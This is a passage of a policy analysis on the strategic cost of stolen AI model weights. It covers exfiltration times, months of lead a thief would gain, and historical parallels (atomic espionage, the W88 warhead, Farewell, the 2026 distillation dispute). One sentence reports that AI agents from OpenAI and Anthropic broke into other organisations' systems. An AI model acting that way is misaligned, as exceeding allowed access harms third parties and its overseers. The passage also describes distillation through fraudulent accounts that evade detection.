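That last limit disappears if the thief stays inside the developer's network. A thief who kept access as long as the Nortel hackers did could take each new model as the company finished it. Most discussion of stolen weights, including the calculations below, assumes a single theft and would understate the harm from repeated theft.

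### The size of the file

A model's file size is its number of parameters, the values set in training, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. American developers seldom publish parameter counts for their best models. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would transfer it in about 2.2 hours.

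Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). The same connection would carry its weights in about 6.2 hours at one byte per parameter, or about 12.4 hours at two. A careful thief would go slower to hide the transfer among ordinary traffic. At a hundredth of the connection's full speed, the one-terabyte file would take a little over nine days.

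Model weights are small compared with the data used to train them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. They carried the training data in suitcases of 15 hard drives each because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. One large hard drive can hold several copies of a one-terabyte weights file.

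Running a single copy does not take many chips either. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia's Rubin R200 has 288, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. A one-terabyte model would fit on seven of the Huawei chips or four of Nvidia's, although running it would take extra memory for intermediate results. The Huawei chip reads its memory at about a fifth of the speed, so the model would answer more slowly. A thief could run the model in one room, but running enough copies to change the balance of power is much harder.

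### How many months a theft would gain

Most estimates in 2026 put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones, though the figure depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

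American officials have measured a longer lag. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. It also found that the model did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that an independent index showed a fairly constant gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. By late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the lag might grow to nine months, because American companies had made distillation harder and Washington had made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad.

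Suppose a thief takes a model that his own laboratories would equal L months later. The theft lets him use a model of that quality L months early. If the stolen model also multiplies the pace of his research by s during that period, he does s × L months' worth of ordinary research in L months. The difference, (s − 1) × L, is extra progress. If he can add his research directly to the stolen model, then at the end of the period he is ahead of where he would otherwise have been by

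L + (s − 1) × L = s × L

months. If he can use the stolen model only as an assistant while he works on his own models, he is ahead by (s − 1) × L.

No reliable estimate of s exists for a Chinese laboratory, so the table assumes two values, 1.1 for a model that helps a little and 2 for one that doubles the pace of research.

| Lag L, in months | Research multiplier s | Extra progress, (s − 1) × L | Largest total gain, s × L |
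|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 4 | 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 7 | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |

The low value of s seems more plausible for models like those of 2026. Chinese developers already say their own models speed up their research, so s measures only what a somewhat better model would add. Testing research ideas also takes chips, which a stolen model does not supply.

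The value of L is less certain than the published lags suggest. Those lags are backward-looking and measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are today. L is forward-looking, since it depends on how long Chinese laboratories will need to match a model that exists now. The two would be equal only if Chinese laboratories kept up their recent pace. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually report the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one requires a forecast of compute, talent and the speed-up from AI itself. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, uses the backward-looking gap for a similar reason, although it says the forward-looking one is often more interesting.

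The published lags also compare only released models, but a thief inside a company's network could take a finished model before its release. If he took it three months before release, L would be seven to ten months instead of four to seven. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, which would reduce the difference. Any time the thief spent getting the stolen model to run would also reduce his gain, which matters more when L is four months than when it is ten.

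### Why the loss might be decisive

The best evidence that a theft could matter a great deal comes from tests of hacking ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. In one test they gave models 41 real vulnerabilities from the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 32.2 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a second test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 17.

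The institutes switched off the American companies' outer safeguards for these tests, so the American scores are close to what a thief would get and better than what an ordinary customer can get. The scores also show that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts another leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills, which sounds much less alarming than twenty against none.

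An attacker does not need a national stock of chips to break into a few important networks. He could use the stolen model for four months to plant hidden access in those networks, and keep that access after the model was out of date. American defenders would have had the same model first, but they would need time to repair the vulnerabilities it found. The tests do not show how this would turn out, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

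A model that could do most AI research by itself would be worth even more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that China might steal such a model just as the model began to speed up its own improvement, and could then start the same process at home even if it had been far behind. In the formula, s would be large and keep growing. At s = 5, a four-month lag would be worth up to 20 months of progress.

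Others stress that the American lead would vanish at once. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote that China could wipe out the lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. Sacks was arguing for faster development, not discussing theft. But if he is right about the size and importance of the lead, a theft worth four to seven months would remove most of it.

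### Why it might not be

Few people explicitly argue that a theft of weights would do little harm. The argument that the loss would not be decisive comes mostly from work on other questions, namely why Chinese AI companies are behind and what helps them keep up.

Chinese laboratories' main handicap is compute. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. If each country ran the same model on the same share of its chips, the United States could do about 16 times as much work with it. According to Hindustan Times, large American technology companies each have more advanced chips than all of their Chinese competitors combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Anthropic,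 an obvious target for theft, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by compute.

The compute gap also makes it doubtful that a thief could stay level for long. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Distillation is one way to follow, and ChinaTalk also lists reading published research, copying proven American methods, and stealing weights. If a theft drew China level, it would have no leader to follow and far fewer chips, so it would probably start to fall behind again unless it could steal the next model too.

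Models also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. A stolen American model would go out of date at the same rate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found that open models have taken half as long with each generation to match that generation's first closed model. If that trend continued, L would shrink and so would the value of a theft. The late-November estimate of nine months suggests the trend may not continue.

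A thief gains less from stolen weights if he already has a good model. In July this looked like a strong objection to calling the loss decisive, since Kimi K3 was free to download and close to the top. The objection was weaker by late November, when the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index that Tom's Hardware cites and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though the gap was partly due to a change in the index's method. Chinese companies have also become less willing to give away their best models. Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights, Ding and Anderson report, and the commerce ministry has proposed limits on the overseas use of models that it considers "world-leading". Such limits would matter most to a criminal group or a small state, since the Chinese government could use Chinese models whether or not their developers published the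 weights.

A single theft of a model like those of late 2026 seems unlikely to be a decisive loss. A gain of four to eight months for the thief would hurt, but a country with 16 times the thief's compute could probably rebuild its lead. The main exception is hacking, because it needs few chips and the damage can outlast the model. The harm could also become too large to reverse if the stolen model can automate most AI research or if the thief can keep stealing. Nobody knows when a model that can automate most AI research will exist, and when one does, its developer might be the only one who knows.

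### The record of stolen weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a government has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, reported no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since.

None of the known losses of weights involved the most capable model of its time, and there is no public evidence that a state was behind any of them. In 2022 hackers took image-generating models from the start-up NovelAI and put them online. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA on an internet forum soon after Meta had begun to share it with approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but those incidents were security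 failures, not thefts of weights.

On September 30, 2026, Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for details of how the companies protect them. He thought that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper of Reuters reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond. No later answer from the companies appears to be public. As a member of the House minority, Khanna cannot force them to answer on his own.

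This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because companies may not notice a theft and have reasons to hide one. Chinese models' test scores are slightly better evidence. If a Chinese company had built its products on a stolen leading American model, its scores should have jumped to the American level, and no Chinese model has stayed at that level for long. But if an intelligence service kept a stolen model for its own hackers, those scores would not change.

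### Who would decide that the loss was decisive

The US response would depend on how serious officials believed the loss was, and they could overestimate or underestimate it. The company would probably assess the loss first, and it would have a financial interest in the conclusion. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would try to find out who stole the model and what the thief was doing with it. CAISI could test what the model could do. The President, advised by his national security staff, would then decide how serious the loss was.

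CAISI could do part of the assessment quickly by testing the company's own copy of the model with safeguards off, without waiting for intelligence from China. Washington has also shown that it will treat individual models as strategic goods. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Washington placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards.

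Officials would need much longer to judge what China could do with the model. They would need to know how many chips China had set aside for it, whether Chinese engineers could improve it, and whether China could steal the next version too. They would also have to agree on how far behind China had been before the theft, and published estimates for 2026 already range from three to nine months.

Congress has tended to move slowly on such questions. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models, with a classified annex. It found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee chairmen compared the situation to that of the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but small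 carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress had to pay for its removal years later.

Investors made the opposite mistake in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and many people concluded that China had caught up. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day. Nearly two years later, China's best models were still about six months behind.

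Politics could push officials either way. Khanna and the House chairmen have already argued publicly that the American lead is at risk, and a theft would seem to prove them right. Trump has repeatedly played down security warnings about AI, while insisting that the United States must stay ahead of China. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported, shortly before a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, that he and Xi expected to meet there. A president would have a reason during such talks to call a theft a manageable loss.

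Delay would weaken the case for a strong response. If L is four months and the government takes six to decide, the thief would have had an equally good model by then even without the theft. A harsh response could still punish the thief and might discourage the next theft, but it could no longer take away the head start, so d in the inequality would be much smaller. To prevent the harm, officials would have to decide within weeks, when they would know a lot about the model but very little about how China was using it.

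## How Washington responded when stolen technology was judged strategic

If the United States held back mainly because the harm was diffuse, it should have responded much more harshly to a theft that threatened the balance of power. Washington has believed several times that it faced such a theft. The Soviet Union obtained the design of the atomic bomb, and China apparently obtained secrets of a modern nuclear warhead. Soviet collectors took so much Western electronics that American officials thought their own laboratories were supplying the Soviet military. In 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of copying America's best AI models.

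### The atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test of the plutonium bomb, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on cruder sketches through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, supplied information independently. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

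The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. In 1951 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the spies had saved the Soviet programme at least eighteen months. The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence.

Washington found out too late to prevent this. American codebreakers in the Venona project had been working for years on intercepted Soviet cables, and they identified Fuchs as a probable source in September 1949. That same month, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. By then no response could stop the Soviet Union from using the stolen information, so d in the inequality depended almost entirely on discouraging future spies.

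The punishments were severe, but they fell on individuals. A British court gave Fuchs fourteen years, which was the maximum because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he spied for it. His confession led the FBI to his courier, then to Greenglass, and then to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. A New York jury convicted the couple of conspiracy to commit espionage in March 1951, and the government executed them in June 1953. The judge called their crime worse than murder and partly blamed them for the Korean War. Yet Greenglass's sketches were worth far less than Fuchs's reports, and evidence made public later suggests Ethel Rosenberg's part was small. Prosecutors never charged Hall, probably because the best evidence against him was in decrypted cables that the government wanted to keep secret. The severity of punishment therefore depended more on whom prosecutors could reach and what they could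 show a jury than on how much harm each spy had done.

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on January 31, 1950, mainly because of the Soviet atomic test. Fuchs had confessed a few days earlier, but Truman seems to have heard of it only on February 1, which does not fit well with some popular accounts of the bomb as a response to the spies. Espionage had more influence on his next decision. In February, military planners warned that Fuchs might have given the Soviet Union a start on the hydrogen bomb as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, and Truman approved one on March 10. The planners overestimated this loss, because the hydrogen bomb designs that Fuchs knew did not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, almost five years after Fuchs had left Los Alamos.

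Truman did not attack the Soviet Union or break off relations with it. Fear of nuclear retaliation can explain only part of this, since the United States had about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949 and the Soviet Union had barely begun to build any. Some Americans wanted a preventive war. The secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested one in August 1950, and the administration disowned the speech. NSC 68, the strategy paper of April 1950, had already considered the idea. It predicted that bombing would fail to make Moscow surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The whole debate was about the Soviet bomb itself, and no prominent official seems to have proposed force as a punishment for stealing the design.

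### The W88 warhead

In 1995 a stranger approached the CIA outside China with a Chinese government document marked secret and dated 1988. It contained accurate details of the W88, a compact thermonuclear warhead for the missiles on American submarines. American weapons scientists were already suspicious, because Chinese nuclear tests in the early 1990s suggested that China was developing a smaller warhead. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the stranger, and nobody has publicly explained why China would reveal its own success.

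Officials and politicians disagreed about how serious the loss was. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, released the public version of a report that all nine members had approved. The Cox Report accused China of stealing design information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and concluded that Chinese designers had information on a par with America's.

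The intelligence agencies had been more cautious in a damage assessment the month before. They agreed that China had obtained basic design information on several warheads, including the W88, and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints, and thought it more likely that Chinese designers had used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. They saw no sign that China had deployed a new nuclear weapon as a result. At the time, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States.

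The search for the thief failed. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, directed the FBI towards Los Alamos and eventually towards Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked there on weapons software. The department fired him in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported the suspected theft. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secret data, because he had copied weapons software onto an unsecured computer and portable tapes. It did not charge him with giving anything to China.

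Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case began to collapse when an FBI agent admitted giving the court false testimony. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge released him with an apology for how the government had treated him. A Justice Department review found that the Energy Department's original inquiry had misled the FBI, because many people at other agencies and contractors also had access to the information in the Chinese document. Nobody has stood trial for giving China the W88 secrets.

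The reforms were all defensive. In February 1998, before the public knew of the suspected theft, President Clinton ordered better counterintelligence at the laboratories. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration in October 1999 to run the weapons programme, and the Energy Department began giving lie detector tests to scientists with access to the most sensitive work.

Washington imposed no sanctions on China over the W88. In November 1999, six months after the Cox Report, it agreed terms for China to enter the World Trade Organization, and in October 2000 Clinton signed a law granting China permanent normal trade relations. Confrontation would also have been awkward when the report came out, because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks earlier, in what Washington called an accident, and Clinton was apologising to Beijing.

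A supporter of the argument from diffuse harm could fairly object that the W88 was a poor test, because the loss never led to a new Chinese force. But Congress believed the loss was grave, and even the members who said so most loudly mainly demanded better security at home and tighter export controls.

### The Farewell affair

Farewell was the French code name for Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB branch that collected foreign technology for the Soviet Union. Between the spring of 1981 and early 1982, he gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents. They showed what technology the KGB had stolen and what it still wanted, and named more than 200 officers who were collecting it abroad. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981, at a summit near Ottawa.

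Gus Weiss, an economist on the National Security Council staff, read the material and concluded that American research was supporting the Soviet armed forces. The Soviets had stolen technology for radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. In 1985 the CIA estimated that about 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western technology.

In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the agency help the KGB get the goods it wanted, but alter them to pass inspection and fail later. Reagan approved, and American companies helped prepare the items. According to Weiss's 1996 article in the CIA's journal, altered chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

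There is little doubt that the deception took place, but how much harm it did is much less certain. Weiss had proposed the operation, so he had a reason to think well of it, and the CIA does not seem to have released records that would let outsiders measure the damage.

The best-known story about the operation has the weakest evidence. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the air force who had worked with Weiss, wrote that the CIA had planted faulty software in the controls of a Siberian gas pipeline. He said the software raised the pressure until the pipeline exploded in the summer of 1982, with about a fifth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Weiss had mentioned flawed turbines but no explosion. A retired KGB officer from the region said that poor construction had caused the only comparable accident that year, which happened in the spring and was repaired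 within a day. The political scientist Thomas Rid also found no contemporary report of the blast, and doubted that the pipeline's controls could have worked as Reed's story requires. The explosion may have happened, but Reed's account is not enough to establish that American sabotage caused it.

Even without the explosion, Farewell is the clearest known case in which Washington answered technology theft with more than legal and trade measures. The inequality helps explain this response. Vetrov's documents came from the KGB's own files, so p was close to one. The value of d was unusually high because once the KGB suspected some of its acquisitions, it had to doubt the genuine ones too. The operation was cheap, and the risk of escalation was low because Moscow could hardly complain about defects in goods it had stolen.

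Western governments eventually used Vetrov's list of names as well. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials, and other countries expelled dozens more that year. By then Vetrov was in prison for a killing unrelated to his spying. The KGB later discovered the spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him.

### The distillation dispute

Chinese AI companies allegedly copied American models through ordinary questions and answers, without taking their weights. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told members of the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

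The case for treating this as a strategic loss depends on how much the copied answers were worth. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that those 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It compares this with an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the examples that DeepSeek's R1 model was trained to imitate. If the total were split equally three ways, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that dataset.

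However, the volume of copying is a poor measure of its value. CNAS argues that well-run companies would not pay for such campaigns unless they worked, but it also explains why nobody can yet say how well they work. To test this properly, researchers would need a Chinese company's starting model, its private data and the copied answers. They would then have to train the model both with and without those answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

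The White House made its accusation against foreign distillers in NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued on April 23. He named no company. He conceded that the distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. But he warned that they could look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that copying let foreign developers strip out safety protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

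The memorandum was milder than AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) makes it sound. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work out best practices with them. The only commitment aimed at the copiers was to "explore a range of measures" for holding them accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments, and sent Beijing a formal message. The American response was therefore a protest, the lowest level on the scale.

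Congress considered going further, and on April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised copying of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier must have evaded access controls, used fraudulent credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such use. Officials may infer the copier's purpose from the volume, coordination and timing of the queries.

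The bill would have the State Department publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would have to vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, and the President could choose to block their property. In the introduced version, the vote is compulsory only for attacks after the government has finished its first assessment, so companies that had already copied American models would face only the optional sanctions. The sponsors also named stolen weights as a threat, but their definition of an attack depends on querying a model, so it does not clearly cover a hacker who copies the weights file. The 2023 Act on trade secrets fits that case better.

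Just Security defends the President's discretion because a sanction he can withhold gives him something to bargain with. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, and Washington had gone three years without using the stricter 2023 Act. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), assumes that the bill would affect "very few additional people and entities".

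By mid-November the bill had still not become law, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was urging Congress to pass it. The bill's supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) mentions four bills on chip controls, and not this one, among the provisions lawmakers were circulating for the defence bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

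### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its strong test scores helped set off a fall in American technology shares. The following week Kratsios accused the company on social media of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, he described a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand that American rules barred it from having. He published no evidence for either claim.

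Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List within days. He and Kratsios said they objected only to covert copying, not to open models or authorised distillation. Not everyone in the American industry supported the accusation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on his company's. Joint British and American tests of K3's hacking ability, which came out the same week, made the loss look less alarming, because even if Moonshot had copied Fable, it had not caught up with the best American models.

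China's commerce ministry called the American claims baseless and hegemonic in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates in full. It said that many American companies distil Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. It promised "all measures necessary" if the United States harmed Chinese interests. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes in the model's architecture.

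The ministry's main factual argument was that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. But a short gap does not rule out copying, because a developer can also use distilled answers late in training, to refine a model that already exists. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot's explanation does not settle the matter either, since a model can have both an original architecture and copied training data.

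In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than ordering or directing them.

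The agencies listed the American models that Moonshot had used and the skills it had copied, but gave no account records or traffic data that an outsider could check. They also said that DeepSeek had distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek has updated both R1 and V3 since, which may explain part of the discrepancy but not the stated dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Such errors do not clear either company, but they make the agencies' other claims harder to accept without evidence.

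The companies that run the models have better evidence. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has not made its records public.

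The agencies recommended only defensive measures. They advised American companies to look for accounts that run day and night without a human pattern of use, and to share what they find. They also suggested that companies secretly give suspected copiers less useful answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes several ways, such as limiting the depth of a model's reasoning or quietly sending the customer to a weaker model. This resembles Farewell in that the collector gets something worse than he expects, but the company changes only its own service and doesn't damage anything inside China.

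Some evidence suggests that such defences work. Two people familiar with Z.AI told Reuters in November that its next flagship model was behind schedule, and one of them said that better safeguards were partly responsible, The Business Times reports. The claim about safeguards comes from a single anonymous source, and chip shortages may also have contributed to the delay.

Washington's most forceful measure that autumn was a chip rule that took effect on November 19. It requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. If Moonshot lost all access to such overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, a person familiar with its operations said, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule addressed a gap in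 the chip controls rather than distillation, and it applies even to companies that have copied nothing. By early December the government did not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot or DeepSeek, or put either on the Entity List, over distillation. The newest bill in Congress on the subject, from October, proposed only voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

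### Late discovery, secrecy and nuclear risk

Washington did more when it thought a theft was strategic, but it put most of the effort into its own weapons, laboratories and defences. It did not openly use force against the Soviet Union or China in any of these cases. Diffuse harm therefore cannot be the main reason Washington held back from using force, although it may help explain why many ordinary thefts brought no response.

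Farewell is an especially hard case for the argument from diffuse harm. The KGB stole from many companies in thousands of separate thefts, much as China later did, yet this led to the boldest known response. Vetrov, an unusually good source, made the difference by providing documents that turned scattered losses into a list officials could act on.

Trade cannot explain the restraint in the two Soviet cases either, because the United States traded little with the Soviet Union. Economic dependence may still matter with China, but Washington has also avoided force against a country it did not depend on economically.

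The timing of discovery limits what these cases can show.

| Case | When the theft happened | When Washington found out | Strongest known response against the thief's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Mainly 1945 | September 1949, after the Soviet test | Prosecution of the spies |
| W88 | By 1988, if the Chinese document's date is genuine | 1995 | None |
| Farewell | 1970s and early 1980s | July 1981, while it continued | Faulty technology, then expulsions by allies |
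| Distillation | From late 2024 at the latest | By early 2026, while it continued | Degraded answers and threats of sanctions |

In the two nuclear cases, Washington learned of the theft years later, when it could no longer take back the advantage. In the other two, the theft was still going on, and officials tried to spoil what the thief would get. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because interference is more useful before the thief has finished. None of the four cases shows how Washington would respond to a single, decisive theft that it discovered within days.

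The known responses are a minimum, because others may still be secret. The public learned of the CIA's deception more than a decade after it began, and only because people involved chose to write about it. If American agencies had fed false warhead data to China in the 1990s, or corrupted a Chinese company's training data in 2026, the public might not know yet.

The cases also do not show how much of Washington's restraint came from nuclear risk, because the rival had nuclear weapons in every one. The Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb when Washington identified Fuchs, and in the later cases the rival had nuclear missiles that could reach American cities. Isolating the effect of nuclear risk would require a strategic theft by a country without nuclear weapons. The closest case is the 1950 debate over preventive war, when American cities were still fairly safe from Soviet bombs. Officials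 rejected such a war even then, partly because they doubted it would succeed.

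## Uncertain attribution and the problem of proof

One explanation is that Washington held back because hackers routed their attacks through other people's computers and nobody could prove that Beijing had given the orders. In terms of the inequality, p was too low. This explanation fits many cases from around 2010, but it fits some later ones better than others.

### From a copied file to a responsible government

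Investigators have to notice the theft, trace it to particular machines, tie the machines to people and tie the people to a government's orders, and any of these steps can fail. If Washington then wants help from allies or a conviction in court, it also has to prove its case in public without exposing its sources, which it may be unable to do.

Theft is harder to notice than sabotage. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* points out that investigations usually begin when a computer misbehaves. Copying a file need not cause any misbehavior. According to Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), one group of Chinese hackers stayed in its victims' networks for an average of 356 days, and in one network for four years and ten months.

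Tracing the machines is difficult because an intruder seldom connects to his target directly. Lin imagines a hacker in Greece who takes over an elderly woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a Pentagon system in San Francisco. Investigators see the Arkansas address, ask the internet provider for the customer's name, and search her computer for traces of the machine that controlled it. The trail may end at the provider if it has deleted its records or if many customers share one address. If the next computer is abroad, investigators need help from a foreign police force or have to hack into it themselves.

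Finding the right computer does not identify the person who was using it. In Lin's story, neither the hacker's identity nor computer forensics can establish whether Russia is responsible. The hacker is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the Pentagon site but never mentioned hacking. International law treats the acts of a state's own officers as acts of the state, but it generally treats the acts of private people that way only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them.

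China's use of contractors makes attribution a practical problem. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains of a hacking operation run by a company in Nanjing. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the company's clients included both the Ministry of State Security and the army. Proving that a break-in came from this company would not show which client, if any, had ordered it.

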